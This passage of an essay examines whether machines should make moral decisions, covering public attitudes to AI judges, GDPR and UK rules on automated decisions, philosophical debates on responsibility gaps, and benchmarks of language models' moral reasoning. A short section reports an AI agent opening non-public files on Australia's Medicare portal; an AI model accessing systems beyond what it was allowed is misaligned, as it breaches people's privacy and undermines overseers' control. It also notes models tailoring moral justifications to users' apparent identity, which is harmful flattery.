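The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) report nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Participants disliked the idea of machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They disliked it even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to giving advice, and making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was difficult to remove.

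*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on how people react to human and AI judges. Participants thought proceedings were fairer before a human judge than before an AI. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some circumstances, participants considered a robot court no less fair than a human one.

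The human judge's advantage seemed to come mainly from participants' belief that he would be more accurate and would consider the case more thoroughly. Whether the parties could voice their opinions, or whether the judge understood their point of view, seemed to matter less. Many participants were therefore comparing a human with a machine they thought would do the job worse, and some might have changed their minds if they had believed it would do the job equally well. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because people also tend to rate a model's predictions as less fair than an analyst's when the predictions are identical.

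In a follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger team that included the same three researchers asked 7,651 participants about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human made some decisions, an algorithm made others, and in a third version a human looked at the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The third version closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among others. That might be because some groups have less faith in human judges to begin with, although this is only a guess.

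This result is awkward for anyone who cites public opinion in support of Susienka. On her account, a judge who glances at a recommendation and approves it has borne hardly any weight, yet the participants thought the procedure was as fair as if the judge had decided alone. The result fits better with the suggestion that a human presence reassures people whatever the human does, at least when they are judging fairness from a description. But the participants were assessing other people's cases. Someone waiting to hear whether she will go to prison might care much more about how long the judge spent on her file.

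People's reactions cannot settle whether a decision was respectful. If surgeons mock a patient while she is under anaesthetic, they disrespect her even if she never finds out. A swindler's victim may feel respected until they lose their money. Most people might likewise be content with a machine judge that wronged them, or feel insulted by one that did them no wrong.

People's reactions can still matter, because what counts as an insult depends partly on what people take it to mean. Keeping your hands in your pockets is fine in itself but rude when someone offers you a handshake. If most people in a country see an automated prison sentence as contemptuous, a government that knows this and automates sentencing anyway shows some contempt. This objection would disappear if people came to see machine judges as normal, which The Regulatory Review presents as possible. Susienka's argument is meant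 to hold even then. She treats a 2021 poll, in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, as a reason to ask why people trust one another so little.

### The right in law

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known attempt to give people a legal right to a human decision, but it has large exceptions. An organisation may make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. National or EU law may also authorise automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, so a government could pass a law letting a benefits office refuse claims automatically. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations.

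These safeguards mostly apply after the machine has decided. They let the woman with the overtime put her case to someone, which would help with her complaint that nobody will answer for the refusal. But they do not require anyone to feel the burden of the refusal when it is issued, and an applicant who never challenges it may never deal with a person. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* also criticises the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review.

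An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals separately with human oversight of high-risk systems, but as a requirement on the systems and not as a right to a human decision.)

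The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These let organisations make significant automated decisions in many more circumstances, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and an official only clicking "approve" should not count as meaningful involvement. British law has therefore moved from a right to a human decision towards a right to human review.

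American law is patchier. Huq describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine whether an offender can safely remain in the community. A judge must therefore make that decision, although the ruling cannot ensure that the judge would have decided differently without the score.

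## The view that organisations and law can supply accountability

A right to human review helps only if someone can answer for the decision. Some philosophers and lawyers think organisations can arrange this whatever machines are like. When a lift falls, the building's owner has to explain why, and an insurer may have to pay. On this view, software could likewise decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, as long as people answer for it. The comparison is imperfect because a lift usually falls when a part breaks, whereas software that learns from data can injure someone while working as its makers intended.

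Suppose an emergency department ranks arriving patients by urgency using software trained on half a million earlier visits. Nurses used to rank 12 in every 1,000 patients too low, and the software ranks only 8 too low. A man comes in with stomach pain. He is bleeding internally, which would normally make his heart race, but he takes a drug that slows the pulse. The software ranks most patients on this drug correctly, but it ranks him low, and nobody can later reconstruct why. He waits five hours. He survives with permanent kidney damage and wants to know who is responsible.

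### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be responsible when a learning system causes harm. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, summarise his reasoning. We hold people responsible for harm on the assumption that they could have known about it and controlled it. A mechanical loom behaves predictably, so if it injures a worker in normal use, somebody failed to foresee the injury or failed to prevent it. A learning system adapts in ways that nobody fully determines in advance, so its makers may be unable to predict what it will do in a particular case, even if it performs very well overall. It would then be unfair to blame the developer or the hospital for the harm to the man's kidneys, and the software itself cannot be responsible. Matthias thought that leaving nobody responsible would offend our sense of justice.

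Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007, and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) sets it out step by step. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

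One reply is that the injured man could blame the hospital for choosing to use a machine it knew to be unpredictable. But its nurses would have ranked four more patients in every thousand too low, so buying the software was probably the right decision, and it is odd to blame people for a right decision. The hospital can still owe an injured patient something even if its decision was right. Much of the later debate is about what injured patients are owed and who owes it.

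A responsibility gap is also different from not knowing who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, and investigators had to work out who had done what. In a true responsibility gap, an investigator who knew everything would still find nobody responsible. A patient who asks the hospital for an answer and gets none cannot tell whether nobody is responsible or the responsible person hasn't been identified, and the hospital may have little reason to help him find out.

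"Responsibility" also covers several things that can be missing separately. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) lists four gaps, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had distinguished in earlier work. There is a gap in culpability if nobody deserves blame for the low ranking. There is a gap in moral accountability if the nurses and doctors who work with the software cannot understand or explain what it did. There is a gap in public accountability if the hospital is public and its managers cannot explain the ranking to a health committee. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, can arise before anyone gets hurt, when people are unable to meet their obligations concerning the system, for example because nobody at the hospital realises that it is their job to check how the software handles patients on heart drugs.

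These gaps need different remedies. Software that showed the reasons for its ranking might let a nurse explain it, but would not make anyone blameworthy. If a law made the developer pay, the man would be compensated, but nobody would learn why he had waited five hours. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise attempts to solve the whole problem with more explainable AI or new liability rules.

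### Keeping the system under human control

Their own proposal is meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to reflect the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to change with them. The hospital's doctors want the sickest patients to go first, so the software should rank by sickness and ignore, say, how much each patient will cost to treat. If the doctors decide to give more weight to possible bleeding, the rankings should change too. The software can meet this condition without a human operator. Software that had learned, without anyone noticing, to favour patients who cost less to treat would fail it even if a nurse approved every ranking.

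The second condition, tracing, requires that somebody involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour. Suppose the only people who understand the triage software work for its developer and think the hospital is responsible for errors. The hospital's manager accepts that responsibility but does not understand how the software works, so nobody meets both parts of the condition. The hospital could fix this by training a senior emergency doctor in the software's weaknesses and putting her in charge of it.

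This would do a lot for active responsibility. A doctor who knew that the drug slows the pulse, and that the software relied heavily on pulse, might have tested the combination before the man arrived. It is less clear that this would close the gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and colleagues want to preserve human moral responsibility for what automated systems do, but a person can understand a system in general without foreseeing a particular error. If the doctor had tested the software thoroughly and still missed this fault, blaming her would seem as unfair as Matthias feared. The title would also be worthless if the hospital gave her no power to change or switch off the software, since she would only be there to take the blame.

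### Answering for harm without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener agrees that it can be unfair to blame her, but thinks she still has to answer to the man. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that harm by AI usually leaves too many responsible people, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability. For a person to be answerable, he proposes, it is enough that she caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require carelessness or ill intent.

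Kiener illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still be appalled if the driver shrugged and said that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand that the driver explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he had taken care. The driver owes them this even if everyone already knows he wasn't at fault, though a few words may then be enough.

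To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and fails to, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener thinks the driver's obligation to guard against hitting people similarly leaves him with something to do after the accident, even though he fulfilled that obligation as well as anyone could. Kiener admits this does not prove his view, but offers it as the best explanation of why the shrug is so offensive.

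Strict answerability resembles strict liability in law, which can make a person pay compensation or even face punishment however careful they were. But someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took care. Strict answerability is easier to accept because an innocent person has to give an explanation and may have to apologise, but does not go to prison.

On this account, the man with the damaged kidneys can ask many people to answer for his long wait. The engineers who trained the software, the testers who passed it, the managers who bought it and the doctors who set it up all contributed to the wait, and each had some obligation to guard against ranking sick patients too low. Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. Someone who contributed a little is still answerable, although the man might reasonably go first to those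 who contributed more. An engineer whose faulty backup program never ran would owe him no answer, because the program had no effect on his wait.

Kiener acknowledges that forty answerable people may help the man no more than none would. The hospital cannot realistically bring all of them to his bedside, and picking one would be arbitrary and unjust. The problem is now practical, and it may be easier to solve than the original one, because an organisation can decide in advance who will speak for the rest but cannot make an innocent person guilty.

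One solution is for someone to volunteer. The senior doctor, for example, might tell the man that she will answer for what happened. Kiener has defended this sort of voluntary responsibility before, and critics objected that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. He now has a better reply, because on his account the doctor was already answerable. By volunteering, she permits others to single her out, so it is no longer unjust to her when they do.

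The doctor can volunteer to answer for the software's mistakes, but offering to accept the blame does not make her blameworthy, just as confessing does not make an innocent man guilty. The volunteer also needs some connection with the harm. If the hospital's chef offered to answer for the software, the patient might feel mocked. Perhaps nobody will volunteer, since the person who does gains little from it. The hospital could deal with this by making the duty part of a senior post, so that whoever takes the job agrees to it beforehand.

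Someone like Matthias could object that he was worried about blame, and Kiener has supplied explanations. Kiener asks why anyone would need blame if people reliably answered for harm, though he would still allow it if their answers showed that someone had been at fault. His view seems right for unforeseeable errors, but nobody can tell whether an error was unforeseeable before investigating it. The hospital's managers may sincerely say that nothing could have been done, and only persistent questioning will reveal that a tester had warned them about the drug in March.

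### Closing the gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame somebody, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

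This may settle only a dispute about wording. A defender of responsibility gaps can stop calling the missing blame "fitting" and say instead that the injured man needs something from somebody, but nobody can fairly give it to him. That position is coherent, since a person can need a kidney even when none is available.

Their explanation of why people believe in gaps is more persuasive. Some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame, so there is no gap. In other cases somebody is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drive. Likewise, engineers who skipped a safety check may be to blame for what a machine does long afterwards. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that a company cannot escape blame by deliberately using a machine to cause harm, because arranging this is itself blameworthy. Robodebt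 fits their account well, since the officials who chose the formula were to blame.

They also object to arguments that ask what we would say if a human had done the same thing, such as Sparrow's argument that a human pilot would face a war crimes charge. If the machine is not a moral agent, a small child might be a better comparison, and we don't think blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

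They argue that we should worry about control gaps instead. A control gap exists when the actual control of a machine or person falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has made him less able to notice and respond to reasons for braking. In practice, the test is whether he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. People who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to ensure that no such gap exists, and they can fail in that duty even if nobody gets hurt. They could fulfil it through safety engineering, meaningful human control or social control, or by making the machine a moral agent.

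Suppose the triage software ranks only 8 in every 1,000 patients too low overall, but 40 in every 1,000 of those who take the drug. If nurses did much better with these patients, and a routine check would have revealed the difference, then the hospital had a control gap and whoever should have done the check is indirectly to blame. If the software was equally safe for patients on and off the drug, the man was probably the victim of an accident. He might reasonably ask who decided that 8 in 1,000 was acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we may tolerate less risk from machines than from people, because we forgive some failings as part of being human. But their account of blame depends heavily on how much risk is considered acceptable, and the patients who bear the risk seldom help to decide that.

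### Contesting the ranking

The law could also let patients challenge the software. A right to contest automated decisions, like the one in European data protection law, suits someone who has a refusal letter and a few weeks to reply. It would help the man in the waiting room much less, because he may not know that software has ranked him, cannot see that the ranking is too low, and is in pain. For the right to help him, a nurse would have to tell him about it and be able to reassess him within minutes.

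After the injury, a right to contest the decision could still get him an explanation and perhaps compensation. It would also put pressure on the hospital to employ someone who could explain the ranking, which would help close the gaps in moral and public accountability. But it relies on injured people to bring challenges, and a hospital could apologise to one patient after another without changing the software, just as Robodebt continued despite tribunal rulings against it.

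A hospital could adopt all of these remedies at once. It could give a senior doctor control of the software, require her to answer for its errors, check the risks for each group of patients and let anyone ask for a nurse.

### Someone who can be hurt

Vallor and Vierkant think that most of this debate wrongly focuses on knowledge and control, which they call red herrings because people often lack them too. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness, stereotypes and the order in which we hear things can affect our choices without our noticing, though researchers still dispute how reliable some of these findings are. There is also evidence that when people explain their own actions, they often make up the reasons without realising it. We hold one another responsible anyway. If a lack of knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, many human decisions would create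 one too.

They imagine a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis that leaves her patient permanently disabled. Even looking back, she cannot say why she got it wrong. Whether or not she deserves blame, both she and the patient know that she is the one who has to answer for it. They then imagine that the patient had instead uploaded his test results to an automated system, which made the same mistake. A medical professional, working in a team with engineers and data scientists, occasionally checks samples of the system's results. None of them has met the patient, and it is not obvious that any one of them owes him an answer.

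In a further version, the professional also invented and built the system, and she runs it alone. She understands the error no better than the team did, but now she clearly must answer to the patient. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the trouble in the team's case arose because so many people were involved, each with only a distant relationship to the patient, and not from a lack of knowledge and control.

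The example does not quite prove this. The inventor has no more control over the particular diagnosis than the team had, but she could have decided by herself not to offer the system, and no member of the team could have. Perhaps we expect her to answer partly because of that extra control. Still, the doctor who cannot explain her own mistake shows that someone can be answerable without understanding what went wrong.

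Vallor and Vierkant explain responsibility by what it does for us. They draw on P. F. Strawson, who thought that practices of holding people responsible grow out of feelings such as resentment and gratitude, and on later philosophers who think these practices help people become more responsible. On this view, being a responsible person is more like a skill, such as mountain biking, than a fixed trait, such as blood group, because people lose it if they don't keep it up. Other people's reactions help them keep it up. If the patient tells the doctor how badly she has let him down, she may be more careful and check her next difficult diagnosis with a colleague.

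This can happen only because she is vulnerable to him. He depends on her for his health, but she could also lose her reputation, confidence or job, and she can feel ashamed. Software has nothing to lose, and although the people who build and run it do, the organisation usually keeps them away from those it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

The accountability gap can remain even when the victim deals with a person. For example, an airline cancels a flight, and an angry passenger goes to the desk. Ten years ago the agent might have telephoned someone and argued on his behalf. Now an automated system rebooks everyone, and she can only point him to an app. He can make her miserable, but they both know that she had almost nothing to do with the cancellation and cannot put it right. The airline learns nothing from her distress. Vallor and Vierkant think the arrangement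 wrongs her too, because her position calls for moral action that she has no power to take.

The nurse at the hospital's front desk could easily end up in the same position. The senior doctor who had agreed to answer for the software would be better placed, provided that she met the man and could get the software changed. Vallor and Vierkant complain that voluntary responsibility does not fully explain why it matters who takes it on, but their own theory suggests that it should be someone to whom the patient can express his anger and who can do something about it. They offer no complete solution, and they note that large companies and bureaucracies had the same problem long before AI. They think AI makes it worse by splitting decisions that one person used to make into pieces that belong to nobody.

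Fines do little to close this gap. They come out of the organisation's budget, and in a public hospital that money might otherwise have paid for nurses. A fine also doesn't require anyone to listen to the man. Vallor and Vierkant think that for very grave harms, a fine will not satisfy victims or restore trust unless particular people also face blame. But a large fine may get the software repaired, which a remorseful engineer cannot do without a budget. That matters a good deal if the aim is to do better in future.

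Dismissal does hurt a particular person, but it may be the wrong person, because it is easier to sack a nurse than the director who bought the software. It also fits badly with the idea that blame helps people improve. Unless the doctor was reckless, the hospital should especially want to keep her, because she has just learned how the drug causes errors in the software.

Public questioning comes closer to the accountability of a human decision-maker, because a named person has to give reasons in front of others, can feel ashamed and may have to promise changes that people will remember. How much it achieves depends on who asks the questions and who answers them. For example, a spokesperson who joined the hospital last month can apologise well without being troubled by what happened.

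### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself, opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October an OpenAI officer answered for this at a parliamentary hearing. Such an agent is much closer to the learning systems that worried Matthias than Robodebt's fixed formula was.

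The hearing gave the company a forum to answer to, in Bovens's sense, without anyone having to decide whether the agent was responsible for its actions. On Kiener's account, it could also be right to question the officer even if he was not personally at fault, because the company was obliged to guard against this kind of intrusion.

An officer in this position can answer for what the company did, such as how it tested the agent, what limits it set and what it will change, but he cannot answer for the agent as a clerk who had opened the files could answer for herself. If members of parliament asked the clerk why she did it, she could tell them what she had been thinking, truthfully or not, and they could ask whether she was sorry. The officer can only explain the agent's behaviour. He also cannot answer for the security of the portal, which is the Australian government's responsibility.

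People who rely on Medicare also have their own claim to an explanation if the files contained anything about them, and an answer given to a parliamentary committee does not meet that claim unless someone also tells them. A committee can criticise a company in public, but it cannot award damages. This hearing can therefore narrow the gap in public accountability while leaving questions of blame and compensation open. Whether it affects the vulnerability gap depends on what happens afterwards, particularly on whether the officer or his company has anything to lose.

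### The wish to blame someone

People may want punishment as well as answers. In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher described a problem he called the retribution gap. He argued that when something causes serious harm, people want to punish somebody, even if a machine did it and nobody deserves punishment. They may then turn on an innocent programmer or user. Manufacturers might also exploit the confusion by encouraging the public to blame the robot. If the wish to punish went unsatisfied often enough, people might lose trust in the law.

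Kneer and Christen tested reactions to a story based on Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online in the US, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 (103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans) after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

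Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether Woods or EMEX2 carried it out, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.207). Ratings differed slightly between countries (p = 0.022), but nationality accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation, and there was no sign that the kind of pilot mattered more in one country than in another (p = 0.44). So people do not seem to treat a machine's war crime as a mere malfunction. This fits Danaher's worry, although people can judge an act wrong without wanting to punish anyone for it. They might also be more forgiving of a mistake by the triage software than of a deliberate massacre.

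Sparrow assumed that we would hesitate to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen review earlier experiments, which give mixed results. In some, people judged AI systems less harshly than humans who had done the same thing, while in others they blamed machines as much as people, or more. If patients turn out to be quite willing to blame software, that would be convenient for hospitals, because the man would direct his anger at the software, which cannot feel it, and might never complain to the managers.

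### Gaps worth keeping

Danaher (2022) has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are a good thing. The paper is about choices in which somebody loses something important whatever we do. A doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Even if she makes a defensible choice, she has failed someone she was supposed to help, and she may regret it for years.

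He describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, accept the choice and its burden, or pass the choice to someone else. Passing it on often just moves the suffering. Social media companies, for instance, employ moderators to look at disturbing material so that the rest of us don't have to, and the work can be traumatic. A machine could make the choice without suffering. But we get the full benefit only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result, because insisting on tracing every outcome back to a doctor would return the burden to her.

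Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices, and only if the machine is reliable and takes account of the competing values. He also warns that people who delegated too many hard choices might lose the ability to make them. His argument therefore does not excuse the hospital for what happened to the man with the damaged kidneys, who was sicker than the patients ahead of him. There was a right answer, and the software got it wrong. The argument would apply if the software had to choose between two equally ill patients for one free bed.

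In that case the hospital could also toss a coin. Danaher accepts that lotteries are sometimes best, but thinks we often want a decision that weighs the considerations, especially when there are many, as when a health service divides its budget between hospitals. Another critic, Ezio Di Nucci, argues that managers who hand such a decision to a machine remain as responsible for the result as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even if making it could not be. Two farmers, for example, can ask an arbitrator to divide a field so that they are not responsible for where she puts the fence.

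The arbitrator, however, can be asked to explain the fence. Danaher is sometimes willing to do without an explanation. He suggests that an opaque system may be better than one that spells out its trade-offs, since doing so can make the burden heavier. He knows that companies might call ordinary choices tragic to avoid responsibility, and to prevent this he wants open discussion before anyone delegates a choice. He also suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm without making any individual liable.

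The family of a patient who did not get the bed might receive money from such a fund, but they would have no reasons for the decision and nobody to ask for them. This is close to what Susienka regards as an injustice. Danaher is right that doctors should not have to carry these choices alone for the rest of their lives, but a hospital can spare them that without leaving a gap in accountability. It can have a committee adopt a rule for choosing between patients, publish the rule and send a committee member to meet the family. The doctor on duty would then not have chosen who got the bed, and the family could still ask someone why the rule was fair.

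## Whether moral judgement can be built into a machine

A hospital can publish its rule for allocating beds and send someone to explain it, but somebody still has to notice a patient whose case nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and decide what to do. That takes judgement, and some philosophers think no machine can have judgement because nobody can write it down.

### Exceptions to the exceptions

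Besides their objection about reasons, Purves and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could judge well. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument that robots run on step-by-step instructions, so programmers could copy human moral judgement only by reducing it to a complete list of principles. If nobody can write that list, no robot can have moral judgement.

The list would have to work for someone who had no moral sense and could only look things up. Suppose the benefits office tries to write such a list for overtime, starting with a rule that counts all income in the month it arrives. After the woman complains, the office adds an exception for pay earned in an earlier year. The next applicant works for a firm that always pays overtime a year late, so the exception hides income she lives on every month. The office adds an exception to the exception, but then a man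 applies whose firm has just stopped paying late. However long the list gets, someone still has to see what the money means for the person who received it.

Philosophers who favour moral rules mostly accept this. Purves and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, who thought human affairs too complicated for any rule of conduct to hold without exceptions. Later defenders of moral rules agree that it takes sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies.

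*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* makes a similar argument with an example from war. An enemy soldier who is bathing or sitting in the sun is a lawful target, but many soldiers would hesitate to attack him, and no designer could train a targeting system on every detail that might make someone hesitate. People can also notice a detail that matters, and stop, when they weren't looking for one. The paper calls these abilities uncodifiable, and adds that if they could be codified, someone would probably have built them into machines already.

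### Machines without a rule-book

That last step is weak, because machines now recognise faces even though nobody has managed to write down rules for doing so. Developers show a system many examples and adjust the numbers inside it until its answers are right. Programmers write step-by-step instructions for how the system learns, but not for the judgements it learns to make.

Language models seem to have learned moral concepts in a similar way, from text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found moral categories in models' internal activity, although nobody had explicitly taught the models morality. It also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity, as people sometimes do.

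A trained model is not a set of rules in the sense that matters to the argument from codifiability, because no official could read its billions of numbers and apply them to a rent claim. If those numbers and the arithmetic that combines them counted as a code, a complete description of a human brain might count too, and then people would also lack judgement. The argument therefore succeeds against Centrelink's averaging program but has little bearing on systems that learn. This does not answer Purves and colleagues' other objection, about reasons.

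Part of the worry remains, because examples, like rules, can't cover every case. A system trained on thousands of ordinary files may go wrong on the first one that differs in a way nobody considered. It is also hard to know which details affected an opaque system's answer. If a targeting system recommends attacking the bathing soldier, we can't tell from the recommendation whether the system failed to detect that he was bathing or detected it and gave it no weight. A language model has very likely been trained on philosophers' discussions of this example, but that doesn't guarantee that a system would pick the man out in drone footage.

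*Practical Judgment* recommends that people judge the machine for themselves, getting to know it as a handler gets to know an animal and learning the signs that a case is beyond its abilities. This seems sensible where the machine's mistakes are frequent and visible. But a nurse using software that ranks 8 patients in 1,000 too low might see one bad ranking in a fortnight, and not learn it was wrong until the patient had left her ward.

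### Rules, verdicts and reasons

Developers have tried several ways of getting good judgement into a model. The most direct is to write down what it should and should not do. This can work for a chatbot with a narrow job, but Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that it cannot work for AI agents, because they face too many different situations. Any list of instructions for them will have gaps and ambiguities, and people cannot review every step without losing the benefit of using agents, so something in the system has to interpret the instructions.

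Another way is to let a model learn from human verdicts. Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned from people's moral verdicts on everyday situations and then judged new ones. The approach is now mostly of historical interest, but its central difficulty remains. A verdict records what someone decided but not why. A system trained on ten thousand old rent decisions may learn to repeat whatever the officials did, including their mistakes. Australian officials spread payslips across the wrong fortnights for decades, and a system trained on their files would have learned to do the same.

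Modern chatbots still learn partly from verdicts, though of a different kind. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the chatbot towards answers that model predicts people would prefer. This makes answers more helpful and polite, but it also rewards whatever the raters happen to like.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put more weight on principles. In its early work on constitutional AI, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles, then trained on the improved versions. The company's 2026 constitution for Claude is much longer and gives the reasons behind its principles. Anthropic hopes that knowing the reasons will help the model handle cases that a rule's author never imagined. If a model knows that the income ceiling exists to find people who cannot afford their rent,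 it may work out that last year's overtime is a poor guide to whether this woman can pay next month.

Giving a system reasons for its rules is risky, because a system that acts on a rule's purpose can mistake that purpose. Someone who thinks a benefits office exists mainly to save money will also depart from the rules, but to claimants' disadvantage. Lazar suspects that Anthropic's approach helps to explain why its programming agent became so useful at the end of 2025, because people could trust it with many kinds of task. But the models may simply have become better at programming.

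### Marking the reasoning

For a time researchers mostly compared a model's verdicts or advice with people's. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a newspaper's ethics columnist, and people rated its moral expertise as rivalling the columnist's, though the ratings measured only how expert the advice seemed. Lazar and his colleagues ran a similar comparison on twelve cases in 2025. Judges who did not know which answers came from models liked the models' answers at least as much as the human ones. Lazar gives such ratings limited weight because length and style sway people.

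Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested language models for omission bias, the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Suppose a vaccine would kill 5 children in a million and the disease would otherwise kill 10. A doctor with a strong omission bias would withhold the vaccine, and five more children in every million would die. Cheung and colleagues found that language models showed this bias more strongly than people do. An appeals system with the same bias might tend to leave mistaken refusals in place, because overturning them would mean acting.

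*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, suggests that matching human verdicts is in any case a doubtful standard. People disagree about dilemmas, and a model can reach the popular answer through terrible reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore marks the reasoning. For this benchmark, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, about 23 for each. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent has to act, for instance by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight between −3, for something badly wrong, and +3, for something essential. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

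The designers applied this to the reasoning that 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, produced before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. Good results in mathematics or programming did not predict good results here. When asked to reason within a particular ethical theory, the models did better with Kant's ethics (65.9 per cent) and utilitarianism (64.8 per cent) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0 per cent), the tradition that relies most on judgement.

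In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these results make models look worse than they are. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written analyses, and an analysis can be good without covering everything on someone else's list. So Zhu and Lazar asked newer models to write lists of criteria too, for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, while its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 70.9. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 88.0 and 68.2.

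They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own instructions, usually by demanding too specific a point. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. However, GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, so the models helped revise the benchmark on which they then scored higher.

*MoReBench* contains a comparison that supports Zhu and Lazar here, though they do not rely on it. To check its criteria, *MoReBench* had experts write careful analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, about 500 words each. Two sets, arguing for opposite conclusions, averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the benchmark's main formula. If good work by experts scores no higher than that, a model that scores 0.7 is hardly failing. The models may have scored higher simply because they wrote more, since longer answers tend to meet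 more criteria.

The list-writing results are less impressive given that Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, captured 85.7 per cent of the philosophers' considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This suggests that listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar also examined what each side had included that the other left out. The models had added many criteria that would suit almost any dilemma, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion (816 against the philosophers' 102). The philosophers had more often added particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career or reputation (152 against 85), and the woman with the overtime needs someone who can spot details like these.

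### Good answers without judgement

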